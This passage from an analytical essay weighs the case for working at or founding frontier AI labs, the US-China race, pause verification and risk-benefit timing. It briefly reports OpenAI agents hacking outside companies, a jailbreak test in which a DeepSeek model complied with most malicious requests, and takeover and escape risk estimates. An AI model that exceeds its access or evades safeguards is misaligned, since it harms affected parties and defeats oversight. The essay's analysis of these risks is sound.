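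He is hardly a neutral witness, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies in his account of these conversations. But *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly critical forum post, also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It adds that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Karnofsky compares the strategy to a campaign in which Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed quickly, since even ten protesters were bad publicity, and he thinks they have kept perhaps half of the pledges or more. Changing the law would have achieved more but was far harder. He believes AI companies could likewise adopt safety measures that wouldn't make them fall behind their competitors, and that a leading lab is well placed to invent them.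 One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers.

But Karnofsky himself says the egg campaign worked because the change was cheap. Slowing down in a race is expensive, so rivals have much less reason to copy a company that does it. He accepts that cheap measures would improve the situation but not make it good, and that getting risk really low would take government rules that bind everyone. Carlsmith is similarly wary of any story in which Anthropic does good at a crippling cost to its business.

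### Who would be left

The case for staying also depends on who would make the decisions if the cautious people left. Suppose 30 of the 100 people who shape a lab's choices are seriously worried, and 20 of those 30 resign. The worried share falls from 30% to 12.5%, or to 10% if their replacements don't share their worries. The lab has then lost two-thirds of the people most likely to object to a dangerous plan.

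Karnofsky has considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expects that AI would slow slightly because fewer talented people would be working on it, but that the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. Although he would like AI to slow down, he thinks the world would be worse off overall.

In the earlier example of two labs, each would rather stop if the other did. Karnofsky told Wiblin that this explains almost nothing about AI, because too many players don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care. He said that if Anthropic pulled out, those players would celebrate their better odds of winning and recruit more easily. He compared competing with them to fighting off tigers, which isn't a failure to cooperate with the tigers. Carlsmith agrees that some competitors seem determined to charge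 ahead whatever anyone else does.

Since Karnofsky said this in July 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive have both changed their public position and now favour a slower pace. Paul Christiano's decision to join OpenAI's board in September 2026 also assumes that the company is open to persuasion. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of irreversible loss of control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

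Christiano sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. He argues that a developer acting alone can strengthen its safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence of danger and work towards common standards, but that reducing risk to an acceptable level would still require coordination within and between countries. He says that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he wants outsiders to judge the company by what they can verify. His case for joining is more modest than the one most employees have to make, because he can hope to reduce the risk without building anything that speeds up the race.

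Christiano has continued to speak publicly about the risk while on OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave in November as a private citizen, he said that by then he considered the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. He said that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to twelve months. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he conceded that few people share this view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If he is right, Karnofsky's comparison to tigers doesn't fit those two companies well, though it may still fit some of the others.

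### When a careful lab lowers the risk

Amodei admits that his strategy contains "a real tension": a leading company has more pull on its rivals, but being ahead also accelerates the field. An example with invented numbers helps to show when the benefit outweighs the harm. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful lab does. If the careful lab stays out, a rival is certain to win, so the risk is 20%. If it enters, the race speeds up, everyone has less time for safety work, and both risks rise by five points, to 25% and 15%. If p is the careful lab's chance of winning, the overall risk in percent is

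15p + 25(1 − p) = 25 − 10p.

| Careful lab's chance of winning | Overall risk if it enters | Compared with 20% if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 1 point worse |
| 50% | 20% | No difference |
| 60% | 19% | 1 point better |

The lab breaks even when its chance of winning equals the risk it adds divided by its safety advantage, which here is 5/10, or 50%. If entering added only two points of risk, a 20% chance of winning would be enough to break even. If entering still added five points but the lab's safety advantage were also five, it would have to be certain of winning to break even.

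Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Revenue and test scores show who is ahead today, but not who will build superintelligence first. Outsiders can compare the labs' safeguards and the behaviour of their models, and CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways, but no method turns such a difference into ten points of catastrophic risk. The five points are even harder to estimate, because that requires knowing how the race would have gone without the lab and how much danger each lost month adds. People who want to found a lab and their critics can therefore both easily pick plausible numbers that support their position.

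The calculation so far also leaves out the lab's effect on its rivals. This is a serious omission because Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If the careful lab's example lowers its rivals' risk by three percentage points, to 22%, entering lowers the overall risk whenever the lab has more than about a 29% chance of winning. If it lowers their risk by five points, entering helps even if the lab will probably lose.

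However, winning only helps if it leaves the lab time to be careful. According to CA23, Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use for alignment research, so much of its assumed advantage could vanish. Even in the best row of the table, the risk of catastrophe is 19%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues more generally that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

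### Safety researchers, capabilities researchers and founders

The argument for working inside a lab is strongest for people whose work mainly makes AI less dangerous. Carlsmith separates the question of whether Anthropic is good for the world from whether his job there is. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on it. By default, people who join an organisation should expect to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith thinks some safety researchers he knows are right to work at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

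Suppose a careful lab has a 40% chance of winning the race to build advanced AI, and its rivals together have a 60% chance. A safety method that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point if the careful lab wins would lower the overall risk by 0.4 points. If only the rivals used the method, the overall risk would fall by 0.6 points, and if every lab used it, by a full point. A safety researcher might therefore do more good at a less careful lab, provided that people there listen.

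This makes it harder to dismiss the objection that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent. If Anthropic draws cautious people away from its rivals, the rivals may become more dangerous. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but accepts adding to the problem because he thinks his project fits much better at Anthropic. The company's founders faced a similar choice when they left OpenAI, and the argument that cautious people should stay where they are would have counted against founding Anthropic.

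Safety work can also speed up AI development. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also easier to sell. A safety researcher still has to estimate how large each effect will be.

The case for doing capabilities research at a careful lab depends almost entirely on whether the lab's success is good for the world. Suppose a researcher's work raises the lab's chance of winning by one percentage point. In the example, this lowers the overall risk by 0.1 points, so the work does net harm if it also adds more than 0.1 points by accelerating the race. An individual probably can't know which effect is larger. The researcher must also trust the lab to stay more careful than its rivals as the pressure grows. Strong technical work may give the researcher more influence over the lab's decisions, but that helps only if the researcher uses it.

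Founders have the most to justify because, like Musk, they add a competitor to the race, and they also attract new investment to the field. If a second careful lab enters the example and adds another five points of risk, the overall risk is 20% even if one of the two careful labs is certain to win, which is no better than if neither had existed. A founder therefore can't rely on being careful. The new lab has to add enough safety to offset its own effect on the race, including when other founders have had the same idea.

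### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics within the AI safety community believe that Anthropic's founders sped up the race, starting before the company existed. At OpenAI, Amodei and several of his later co-founders helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models. They also published research showing that such models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. The critics argue that this work showed competitors how to build better models before Google's leaders were willing to invest as much as that required. They say the founders then made matters worse by starting a company that had to compete to build more capable models.

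At OpenAI, Amodei argued for scaling up quickly because getting ahead would leave time to be careful. The result attracted more competitors, though they might have arrived soon anyway. This is a reason to doubt the plan, but it doesn't show that founding Anthropic was a mistake, because GPT-3 already existed by then.

Carlsmith replies to the charge of racing by weighing it against what Anthropic does well, such as publishing alignment research and sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he points out that this exercise can mislead unless one also imagines what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be making OpenAI or Google more careful, and others might be advancing capabilities there just as fast.

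Another reply draws on Karnofsky's prediction that AI would slow only slightly if every worried person left. If he is right, Anthropic, which employs only some of those people, can't be speeding it up very much. But this is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that Anthropic strongly affects what other companies do. A lab that can get other companies to adopt better safety practices can probably also get them to build faster. The two effects don't have to be equally large, but defenders of the strategy have to explain why Anthropic would affect safety practices a lot and speed only a little.

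### How the need to stay ahead breeds distrust

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh quit in the late summer of 2026, published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, on 26 November and updated it on 1 December. Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the company's founders were sincere and that its staff are unusually altruistic, and credits Anthropic with making sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

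Zarkesh objects to where the founding belief has led. If people think their own lab is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like altruism, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. According to the letter, Anthropic at first wasn't sure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a promise to pause under certain conditions even if other labs didn't.

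The same belief gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors. If OpenAI were just as careful, Anthropic would lose its safety argument for racing against it. Zarkesh says this pressure also affects individuals, because employees who start to trust other labs have to consider that their own work may be doing harm. The letter calls this deeply unsettling and says its author recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

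This matters most when labs try to agree on a slower pace. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text and which labs normally guard closely. Zarkesh considers this an act of good faith that could help labs agree on a common way to pace development. The letter also concedes that the measure is only a rough guide to danger, and that OpenAI may prefer it for competitive reasons. But because every measure has flaws, Anthropic could find a reasonable objection to each one, and even its staff might struggle to tell whether they were being careful or protecting their lead.

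The earlier example can include this harm. Suppose an agreement would reduce the risk by ten percentage points, and the careful lab's distrust makes an agreement 20 percentage points less likely. The distrust adds two percentage points to the risk, and the lab now needs a 70% chance of winning to break even, up from 50%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a lab could be safer than every rival and still make the world less safe by obstructing a deal.

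Anthropic does not seem to have answered the letter publicly. The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's essay from the same month, in which he says that the company's record supports its strategy and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. He also proposes legislation that would require audits, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and slow all frontier AI development, and he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety. A company that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to ask for these measures. But proposing a rule is easier than accepting one that a competitor designed, and Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

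Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If careful work isn't enough to control superintelligence, it matters much less which lab wins, and the case for keeping Anthropic ahead is weaker.

People who resign have their own reasons to believe that resigning was right, and Zarkesh's letter is one person's account. Distrust of a rival can also be correct. A lab's staff could tell whether their distrust is justified or just convenient by writing down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn their trust, then seeing whether they change the conditions once the rival meets them. Zarkesh doesn't ask Anthropic to close, and thinks it could still do a great deal of good if its people questioned the beliefs that put it in the lead.

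## Racing China and other rivals

The US government could order all American labs to slow down, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. People who defend building superintelligence on national-security grounds therefore argue that competition with China would make stopping unsafe, even if every American lab wanted to stop.

### The case for getting there first

Amodei has made this argument in essays since 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he stressed that democracies should have "the upper hand" (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei essays*, 2026). In January 2026 he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes him saying that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and that its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

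In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that falling behind in AI would be very dangerous. He imagines a data centre doing the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research. A country without such AI, or three years behind, might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries.

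Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, which includes a chapter called "The free world must prevail". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites him among the writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a similar concern in September 2026, when he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

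Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the fullest statement from a lab, argues that authoritarian rule has always had a limit because rulers need people to carry out surveillance and arrests. Powerful AI might remove that limit. A researcher who believes this can see quitting as helping authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology may mean that one "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

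Competition with China justifies racing despite a serious chance of extinction only if China is close enough to overtake the United States and likely to continue if democracies stop. A Chinese victory must also be roughly as bad as the catastrophe that racing risks, and the winner must be able to control what it builds, since otherwise it hardly matters who wins.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or stop. Winning scores 10, losing to the other country scores 2, and extinction scores 0. If both stop, each scores 7. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so scores 6 on average. These scores are invented. The first table ignores the risk of extinction. Each cell gives America's score, then China's.

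| No extinction risk | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America stops** | 7, 7 | 2, 10 |
| **America races** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

America scores higher by racing, whether China stops (10 instead of 7) or races (6 instead of 2). The same is true for China, so both race and score 6, although both would score 7 if they both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop is unreliable unless something enforces it, because each side would gain by breaking it.

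Now suppose that superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. Every score halves except the one for both stopping.

| 50% extinction risk | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America stops** | 7, 7 | 1, 5 |
| **America races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

America still does better by racing if China races, but it now does better by stopping if China stops, because winning alone is worth only 5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare. Parfit's coordination problem has the same structure, since each of its two labs prefers to stop if the other does.

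If x is the extinction risk, the first game turns into the second when 10(1 − x) falls below 7, which happens when the risk exceeds 30%. So a person can believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. But the threshold depends on how good it would be for both sides to stop. Someone who thinks a halt would let people solve alignment and then build superintelligence safely might score it at 9.5 instead of 7, which would lower the threshold to 5%.

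When the shared risk is higher, each side also needs less trust in the other to justify stopping. At a 50% risk, stopping is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to stop, while at an 80% risk, a 14% chance that the other side will stop is enough.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to a situation in which everyone might be safer slowing down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games. They differ in what each side would do if it knew the other had really stopped.

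### Rivals who want to race

The stag hunt also requires both sides to believe in the danger. If China's leaders put the extinction risk at 5%, racing alone is worth 9.5 to them, so they will race whatever America does. An American government that puts the risk at 50% would then score 3 by racing and 1 by stopping, so it would race too, even if it wanted a deal.

This is close to Karnofsky's view of the AI companies. He told Wiblin that he accepts the ordinary moral rule behind not littering, that people should do what would work out best if everyone who thinks like them did the same. He doesn't think the rule condemns working at Anthropic, because he could infer almost nothing from his own withdrawal about what the other developers will do. He suspects that some of them would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in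 history.

Karnofsky didn't say how many such people there are, and beliefs about risk can change. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had hacked into outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios, he later said that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest. Such a statement is easy to make, but it is some evidence that he doesn't simply want to race.

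Karnofsky's claim also matters less for laws than for voluntary pledges. A government can order a company to stop whether or not its managers are worried. A government that wants to race is a harder problem, and officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington wants to. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

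### How far behind China is

China trails badly in computing power. According to Anthropic, the gap appears to be widening, even though Beijing has invested enormous sums in its chip industry. The company cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic said American systems were "at least several months ahead". A month earlier, according to the Miami Herald, Bessent had put the lead at three to six months but dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up fast. By late May he was telling reporters that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. Even a six-month lead, which may be substantial in a field that moves this quickly, leaves little time to solve alignment.

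Anthropic says Chinese labs stay so close with so few chips because they have very good researchers, exploit loopholes in American export controls, and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic competes with these labs and has lobbied for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. If this explanation is right, though, it weakens the case for racing in a way Anthropic does not discuss, because a researcher who advances the American frontier to beat China also gives Chinese labs better models to copy. If American models stopped improving, Chinese labs could still catch up, but they would then have to advance the frontier with far less computing power.

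Anthropic proposes blocking the copying and closing the loopholes, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, whereas a two-year lead might leave six months for safety work. The plan is sensible, but it works only if American companies spend those six months on safety, and each has a reason not to if they are also racing one another.

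The size of the American lead also limits who can use the argument to justify their work. In the same interview, Amodei counted three to five companies near the frontier in the United States and one in China. If any one of the American companies closed, the others would still be ahead. Fear of China may therefore justify having a frontier AI industry in the United States, but it is a much weaker justification for running a particular lab, and weaker still for working there as an engineer.

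### Whether China would stop

The public evidence on China's intentions is thin and mixed. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models. But *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) describes the planned protocol as a way to keep those models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Both governments could agree to that without slowing their own AI development.

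In his September essay, Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate to slow AI down and then try to bring in authoritarian governments. He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay. This tells us little about how China would respond to an offer of equal limits, because Amodei didn't propose equal limits. A government that hears a call for a slowdown together with a call to cut off its chips will suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

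Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. But Anthropic also notes that Beijing's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to getting AI into the economy and the state, which a country can do with models slightly behind the best.

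People who favour export controls think that a large American lead would make China more willing to negotiate. Bessent said that Beijing wants to talk about guardrails only because of this lead. The forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. Both effects could be real. In the stag hunt, anything that convinces China that America wants to dominate it makes China less likely to stop, which gives America more reason to race.

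On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote that the United States should not pause AI development unless China does too. He called the chance of China joining "very low", "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). His position is consistent, because someone who prefers a joint halt but doubts that the other side will join should race in both games. But his forecast, like other forecasts of a race, may help cause one.

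### How bad losing would be

Whether America should race depends heavily on how bad defeat is compared with extinction. Suppose the extinction risk is 25% if China builds superintelligence alone and 60% if both countries race, because haste makes a race more dangerous. If defeat scores 2, as in the tables, America's expected score is 1.5 if it stops and 2.4 if it races, so it should race. If defeat scores 5, America's expected score is 3.75 if it stops and 3 if it races, so it should stop and let China win. If defeat is as bad as extinction and scores 0, America should race even if the race has a 99% chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept that conclusion, which suggests that few people think defeat is as bad as extinction.

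Amodei warns that AI could make repression permanent, and a permanent tyranny over billions of people would be one of the worst things that could happen. But people would still be alive, and some might eventually find a way out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts AI-powered police states among the dangers humanity can probably survive, and treats loss of control as worse because nobody could reverse it. It is also unclear how a lead in AI would let a country dominate others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances would no longer matter.

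An American victory would carry political dangers of its own. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, and that a fully automated army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. Winning the race wouldn't prevent such abuses, though democracies may be better at guarding against them.

Anthropic also argues that a Chinese winner would be less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety tests as of 2025. In an American government test using a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test is good evidence of weaker protection against misuse but poor evidence about who could control a superintelligence, because a model can refuse to help criminals and still be badly aligned.

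Nobody has yet shown that they could control a superintelligence. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for aligning one, and Bengio thinks neither the United States nor China can build one safely. If they are right, it matters less which country wins the race, because the AI would probably end up in control either way. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch" in world politics. A defender of racing can fairly reply that control may be difficult but possible, and that a careful developer with enough time has a better chance of achieving it.

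Racing could also start a war before anyone wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles but can't easily measure an adversary's AI, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. If one side feared that the other's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines, it might strike while it still could. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, but in a crisis a government might strike even if its fear were unfounded.

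Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Axios that inside the lab there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His remark about paranoia is one person's impression after four months at the company. It doesn't show that the fear of China is wrong, but it is a reason to check that fear against evidence such as China's shortage of computing power.

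### Why a pause needs inspectors

The most practical objection to stopping is that an unverified pause rewards whoever cheats. If democracies paused while China secretly trained a superintelligence, they would have given up their lead for nothing. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

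Even imperfect inspections could be enough to deter cheating. With an extinction risk of 10%, the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country scores 9 by racing in secret and 7 by keeping the agreement. If inspectors catch the cheating early and both sides return to an even race, the cheating country scores only 5.4. Once inspectors have more than about a 56% chance of catching it in time, cheating scores lower on average than keeping the agreement. In the stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat, so inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other has stopped racing.

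*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Frontier training takes thousands of such chips, so a large project is hard to hide.

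Research is harder to inspect than chips. A better algorithm could let a small cluster do the work of a large one, and the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. The proposal also acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead under an agreement and that sensitive information might leak. Even a deal between the United States and China would probably hold for only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere, because some other country would catch up.

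These problems are serious, but they are reasons to start building an inspection system early. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs already evade American chip controls. Inspectors would first have to find those chips, and that will get harder as more of them spread.

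## Benefits said to be worth the risk

Fear of rivals can lead people to build superintelligence reluctantly, but many researchers would want to build it even without competitors, because they think success would do enough good to justify a real chance of extinction. When Sun asked lab researchers why they carried on, this answer was more common than fear of rivals.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Doctors might then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and people might live to about 150. The hopes Sun described to 80,000 Hours also include goods so cheap that nobody has to pay for a house or a car, and a universal basic income that would let people give up paid work and concentrate on their relationships and communities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,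 the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) adds that an aligned superintelligence could protect against other catastrophes by helping countries avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

Anthropic's staff expect many of these benefits sooner than the American public does, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied that the US economy would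 grow by 5.4% in 2030. The median staff member's answers implied growth of 17.1%, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four and a half years.

A risk that horrifies outsiders may look more acceptable to staff at AI companies, who expect larger benefits from AI, and sooner. Staff may expect more because they know more about what is coming, but people who already expect great things from AI are also more likely to join an AI company.

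### Why a 90% risk can look acceptable

People usually assess a gamble by its expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10.

Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and L years if it arrives and goes well. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With p as the probability of extinction, building it gives people an expected (1 − p) × L years. This is more than 40 whenever

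p < 1 − 40/L.

| Years left if AI goes well (L) | Risk below which expected life gets longer |
|---|---|
| 60 | 33% |
| 120 | 67% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die fairly soon without some kind of rescue. He assumes that people saved by superintelligence would live for another 1,400 years on average. This is how long they would live if they always had the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. Amodei's figure is a lifespan of 150 years, which would leave a 30-year-old with another 120.

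Few people would accept a 90% risk of death, so the calculation must differ from how they think. One possible difference is that it values every extra year equally. According to the formula, someone with 40 years left should take a pill that instantly kills nine in ten of those who take it and gives the rest slightly more than 400 years to live. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would even toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, so he tries a version in which each additional year is worth less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics. People with those preferences would refuse the coin toss, but they would still take the pill if its risk were below about 82%.

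Discounting the distant future changes the result more. If people discount the future by 3% a year, as in another of Bostrom's versions, the highest acceptable risk for a 1,400-year life falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of those centuries count for very little. The simple formula also leaves out people who aren't born yet, and it assumes that everyone gets the longer life and that the only alternative to building superintelligence now is never building it.

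### How much extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

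An example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compounded continuously, and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's, and score a year of life at today's level as 6. A year's score might be 6 + ln c if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer, or 7 − 1/c if it falls quickly. Both scores start at 6 and at first rise equally fast. The planner stops the AI when the chance of survival multiplied by the score is highest.

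| | Value fades slowly (6 + ln c) | Value fades quickly (7 − 1/c) |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to run the AI | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Consumption by then | 55 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
| Extinction risk accepted | 33% | 4.4% |

Two planners could agree on everything about AI and still accept very different risks of extinction, because they disagree about how much extra wealth benefits someone who already has enough. If that benefit shrinks quickly as people get richer, no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%.

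Another healthy decade of life can be worth having even when more money isn't. If AI also doubled the time people had left to live, the 14% limit would rise to 57%. Bostrom reports a similar result from Jones's own model, in which the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI can also reduce mortality. For people who are already comfortable, abundance alone is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction, and the argument depends mostly on medicine. Someone in severe poverty could reasonably value abundance much more.

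### Now or later

Hardly anyone wants to give up superintelligence for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose an indefinite ban, but according to Bostrom, even they seem to favour building it eventually. For most people who want to stop, the choice is between building it now and later, when it may be safer.

Delaying superintelligence means that more people die before the cures arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year, so a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of at most about 7.5% of the people now alive. The number of lives lost to the delay would be lower, since superintelligence wouldn't have saved all of them and might have killed them. On this rough count, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the extinction risk by more than 7.5 percentage points, for example from 20%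 to 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, couldn't justify a ten-year delay even if it removed the danger completely, but could justify a two-year delay that cut the risk by more than 1.5 points.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models extinction risk as falling by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the loss of lives that superintelligence would have saved. In the paper's tables, the best delay is about eight months for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If safety research makes no progress, waiting does not reduce the risk, and launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk.

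The delays are short partly because of a simplification. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that one in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year. This is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%, because most people die old and most people alive today aren't old yet. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula gives very different results. The table assumes that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

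| Extinction risk today | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The longest delays in the table are too long, because today's population would age and a larger share of it would die each year. But someone who fears a 20% risk and expects steady progress in safety would still have reason to wait for years.

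Researchers also disagree about whether waiting would make AI safer, and how quickly. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best under some of the assumptions. Bostrom favours a short pause once a dangerous system exists, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

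The best date also varies from person to person. An 85-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, whereas a healthy 25-year-old almost certainly would. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. By the same reasoning, a young, healthy and well-paid AI researcher has unusually little to gain from hurrying. Such a researcher could still be hurrying for other people's sake, but would then need some idea of whether those people want the hurry.

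### Counting people who aren't born yet

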